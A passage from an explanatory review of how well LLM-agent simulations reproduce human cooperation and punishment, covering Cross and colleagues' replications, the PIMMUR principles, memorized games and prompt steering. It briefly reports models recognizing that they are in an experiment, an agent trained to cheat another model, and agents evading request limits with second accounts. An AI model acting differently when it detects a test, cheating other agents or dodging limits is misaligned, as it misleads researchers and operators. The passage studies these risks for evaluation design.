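Averages also hide differences between individuals. If 40 of 100 players always cooperate and 60 never do, the rate is again 40 percent, but a reward for cooperating would be wasted on the 40 who would cooperate anyway.

### Which components make agents respond like people

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) tested whether agents react to a rule change as people do. They began with a simple GPT-4o agent and added components only when it failed to reproduce a published human result. Each component is an extra question the model answers before acting.

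The first target for simulation was third-party punishment, in which a bystander pays to punish someone who has treated another person selfishly. A player with $10 gives nothing to a partner, and a bystander can spend $2 to take $6 from that player. The bystander then meets a newcomer, who knows whether the bystander punished the player. The newcomer can send the bystander money, which is tripled, and the bystander decides how much to return. In the human study, newcomers sent more to bystanders who had punished than to those who had not, and the bystanders who had punished returned a larger share.

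Without personas, every agent punished, so there were no non-punishers to compare. Once personas gave the agents different backgrounds and attitudes to fairness, some agents stopped punishing. Newcomers still sent about the same amount to bystanders who punished and those who didn't, until Cross and colleagues added a question about what kind of person the partner was and how the partner might respond. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning theory of mind.

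| | People | Agents with personas | Agents with personas and theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to punishers | 61.9% | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Sent to non-punishers | 45.5% | 48.0% | 41.0% |
| Returned by punishers | 45.3% | 59.0% | 55.0% |
| Returned by non-punishers | 36.9% | 48.9% | 45.0% |

Cross and colleagues count an effect as reproduced if it is statistically significant and goes in the same direction as in people. This standard is lenient because it ignores the size of the effect. Punishing raised the amount sent by 16.5 percentage points among people but by only 9.0 among agents. The agents also varied too little, as they did in the networked dilemma. The standard deviation of the amounts sent was about 38 points for people and between 13 and 16 for agents.

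The second target was a study of gossip and ostracism in a public goods game. In each round, players in groups of four decide how much of their own 10 points to contribute, the pot doubles, and the players then change groups. In one version, players can send a note about a group member to that person's next partners. In another, they can also vote to exclude someone for a round. Among human players, gossip raised contributions and the threat of exclusion raised them further. Contributions fell over time in the basic game and the gossip version but rose when players could exclude one another.

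Agents with personas and theory of mind reproduced three of these six patterns. When Cross and colleagues also asked the agents how best to maximize their long-term earnings, they reproduced five, but contributions in the gossip version stayed flat. Asking about emotions made the match worse, and contributions with gossip alone then exceeded those with both gossip and exclusion.

The question about earnings gives agents a goal as well as something to think about, so the improvement may come from the goal. Cross and colleagues tried several designs and kept the one that fitted, so the fit is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. They did check that the final design still reproduced the punishment results.

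They then used the agents to make new predictions:

- When the newcomer could not learn whether the bystander had punished, and the bystander knew this, punishment fell from 64.8 to 48.9 percent.
- When groups could talk before each round of the game with gossip and exclusion, contributions rose from 35.8 to 38.2 points per group, apparently out of a possible 40. The gain was largest in the first round.

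Cross and colleagues attribute the drop in punishment to concern for reputation, and the punishment that remains in private to moral motives. That conclusion needs to be tested on people, which they name as the next step. GPT-4o punished every time without a persona, so the private punishment may come more from the model's default behavior than from anything it shares with people.

### Recognizing the experiment

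An agent may also match people because it knows how the experiment is supposed to turn out. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) lists this among six threats to claims about human behaviour. Its name comes from the initials of six requirements, against which the researchers checked 576 simulation studies from 350 papers:

| Requirement | Public goods and commons | Cooperation and trust | All studies |
|---|---|---|---|
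| Profile: agents differ from one another | 80.0% | 75.9% | 85.4% |
| Interaction: agents react to one another's real actions | 96.4% | 96.6% | 92.6% |
| Memory: agents retain information between rounds | 95.5% | 92.3% | 83.5% |
| Minimal control: the prompt does not dictate the result | 57.9% | 54.2% | 46.7% |
| Unawareness: agents cannot identify the experiment | 10.5% | 29.2% | 37.7% |
| Realism: the comparison is with human data | 29.6% | 36.0% | 36.1% |

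The percentages leave out studies that did not report enough to judge, so the researchers regard them as upper limits. Only 14 of the 576 studies met all six requirements. Studies of public goods and commons, the kind of problem that GovSim simulates, are especially likely to fail the unawareness requirement.

Researchers tested whether models recognize an experiment by showing them its prompts and asking what the experimenters were studying and what they expected to find. Six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, answered correctly 65.2 percent of the time overall and about 91 percent of the time for public goods and commons studies. Older models scored 50.8 percent in a pilot. The researchers conclude that the recognition problem grows as models improve, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so the difference could also come from the choice of studies.

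A model's ability to identify an experiment when asked doesn't show that it uses that knowledge during play. The researchers came closer to testing this in a simulation of friendships among three agents. According to a well-known theory, such groups drift toward "balanced" patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. When the prompt stated who liked whom, 60.7 percent of groups ended up balanced, and some agents cited the theory in their reasoning. When agents instead had to work out the relationships from conversation, the figure fell to 34.4 percent. But this change also gave agents less certain information about one another, which could lower the figure even if no agent recognized the theory.

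Human volunteers also know that they are in an experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites a finding that economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games. A comparison can therefore be faithful even if the agents know that they are in a study, as long as they don't know the result.

### Steering by the prompt

A prompt can also produce the result that researchers then report as a discovery. Researchers can test for this by deleting the suspect sentence and checking whether the result still appears. In a simulation of fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe whatever fits one's existing views. *The PIMMUR Principles* removed this instruction, and the share of agents that ended up believing the false story fell from 56.1 to 32.8 percent.

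Their estimate that about half of all prompts involve steering is less certain. It comes from the same six models, whose results varied widely. Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 73.1 percent of the prompts, while GPT-5.6 Terra passed 28.0 percent. The models also tended to flag personality descriptions that human reviewers considered legitimate. For example, a selfish persona is a flaw in a study of how people in general play a public goods game, but not in a study of how selfish people play it.

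None of the five simulations that the researchers reran was a social dilemma. The networked prisoner's dilemma is one, and its prompt told agents that their neighbours were human. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues report that this wording substantially affected behaviour, so a short factual claim can evidently change the result without any instruction about how to behave.

### Familiar games in the training data

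An agent may repeat moves described in its training data even if it does not identify the experiment. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about the prisoner's dilemma, and the human studies that Cross and colleagues reproduced appeared in 2014 and 2016, long before GPT-4o. The match with human groups could therefore partly reflect memorization of the published results.

Researchers can check for this by changing the story while keeping the payoffs the same. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a systematic way to do this for the public goods game, the trust game and several others. The researchers describe the same decision in different ways and vary the payoffs at random. Using some of the descriptions, they fit a formula that predicts a model's choices from the payoffs, then test it on a description they left out. If it predicts much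 less accurately than a formula fitted to that description, the model's choices depend on the wording as well as the payoffs.

Curvo and colleagues tested a version of the GovSim fishery that is about trash instead of fish. GPT-4o-mini agents succeeded in it although they had emptied the lake in the original, so the story affects their behavior. But this doesn't show that they had memorized a game about fishing.

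Hiding the game's name is a weaker precaution. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called the actions green and brown to make the prisoner's dilemma harder to recognize, but they report no comparison with the usual names, and a model can still recognize the game from its payoff table. *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests using models such as Talkie-13B, whose training data consists only of historical texts and so should not include later experiments. Such a model would presumably also play less capably.

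### Copies of one model

Agents that are copies of one model can agree because they share that model rather than because of social interaction. To detect this, researchers can compare how much behaviour varies among the agents with how much it varies among people, then give the agents different personas or models and see whether the result changes.

Personas have had mixed success. They ended the uniform punishment in Cross and colleagues' experiment, and they lowered the share of balanced friendship groups by 14 percentage points. In the networked dilemma, however, labelling agents as students, giving them a gender, or varying the randomness of the model's output made no real difference. The student and gender labels were much less detailed than Cross and colleagues' personas.

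A study meets the profile requirement in *The PIMMUR Principles* if its agents have any one of six kinds of description, such as an occupation or a personality, so a hundred copies of one model with different jobs would pass. Comparing the variation among agents with the variation among people is a better standard, because it shows whether the descriptions made the agents differ enough.

### Rules and surroundings

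In *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, a critique without experiments, Li and Tao (2026) argue that better agents would not be enough for social simulation. They say researchers often accept a simulation because its conversations sound human, although an agent can sound convincing and still decide in the wrong way. They also argue that much of what happens in a society depends on its rules, who learns what, and who acts when.

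The SovSim groups that collapsed under a boss support the last point. How information spreads also matters. If a prompt announces a new catch limit, every agent knows about it immediately, whereas in a real fishing village some people would hear late and others would not believe it. A simulation could therefore overstate how quickly the limit works, even if its agents otherwise behave like real fishers.

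Some researchers reply that agents who behave enough like humans would form realistic groups without such detail. Others worry that explicit rules would reduce agents to narrating the output of a fixed model. Li and Tao answer that leaving the rules out only moves the assumptions into prompts and program settings, where they are harder to inspect.

They recommend repeating runs with different random seeds and reworded prompts, removing one mechanism at a time, and adding negative controls. A negative control is a change that should make no difference, such as renaming the fishers. If it changes survival as much as a new law does, the law's apparent effect may be due to how the prompt happened to be worded.

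### Separate standards for the two uses

How closely a simulation needs to match human behavior depends on its purpose. A government that wants to know whether fishers will obey a new quota needs agents that respond to the quota as fishers would. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues accept that matching the overall level of cooperation may be enough to forecast a similar level under similar conditions. To predict the effect of a new rule, researchers also need each agent to respond as a person would, as the subsidy example shows.

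Claims about how AI agents treat one another do not depend on the agents behaving like people, and *The PIMMUR Principles* explicitly exempts studies of machine groups from its requirements. Simulations that use identical agents may even be realistic, because one company could deploy thousands of agents that run on the same model.

Recognition and steering are also a problem for this second use, but for a different reason. An agent that cooperates because it has recognized a famous game may not cooperate when the same conflict arises during its work. If researchers prompt agents to be fair, the result applies only to operators who would write that prompt.

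These studies need test conditions close to those of deployment, rather than human data. For example, agents from several companies might share a database that slows down for everyone when it receives too many requests. A realistic test would give each agent a real task, a deadline and the ability to send requests, without mentioning a dilemma. An agent that limited its requests would then face a consequence its operator cares about, such as a late report, instead of losing points that have no use outside the game. Tools also give agents ways to defect that a choice between two actions leaves out, such as opening a second account to get around a limit.

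The population should also be mixed, with different models, different instructions and some agents built to exploit the rest. CoopEval's cross-play varies only the models. In an experiment by Piche and colleagues, a newly trained agent learned to cheat GPT-OSS-120B, which suggests that a test without exploiters could miss a lot.

Simple games would still be useful if they predicted behaviour in such settings. According to its title, *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) finds such a link for teams of agents doing scientific work. But members of a research team largely share a goal, so the same games might not predict how agents behave when they work for competing owners.
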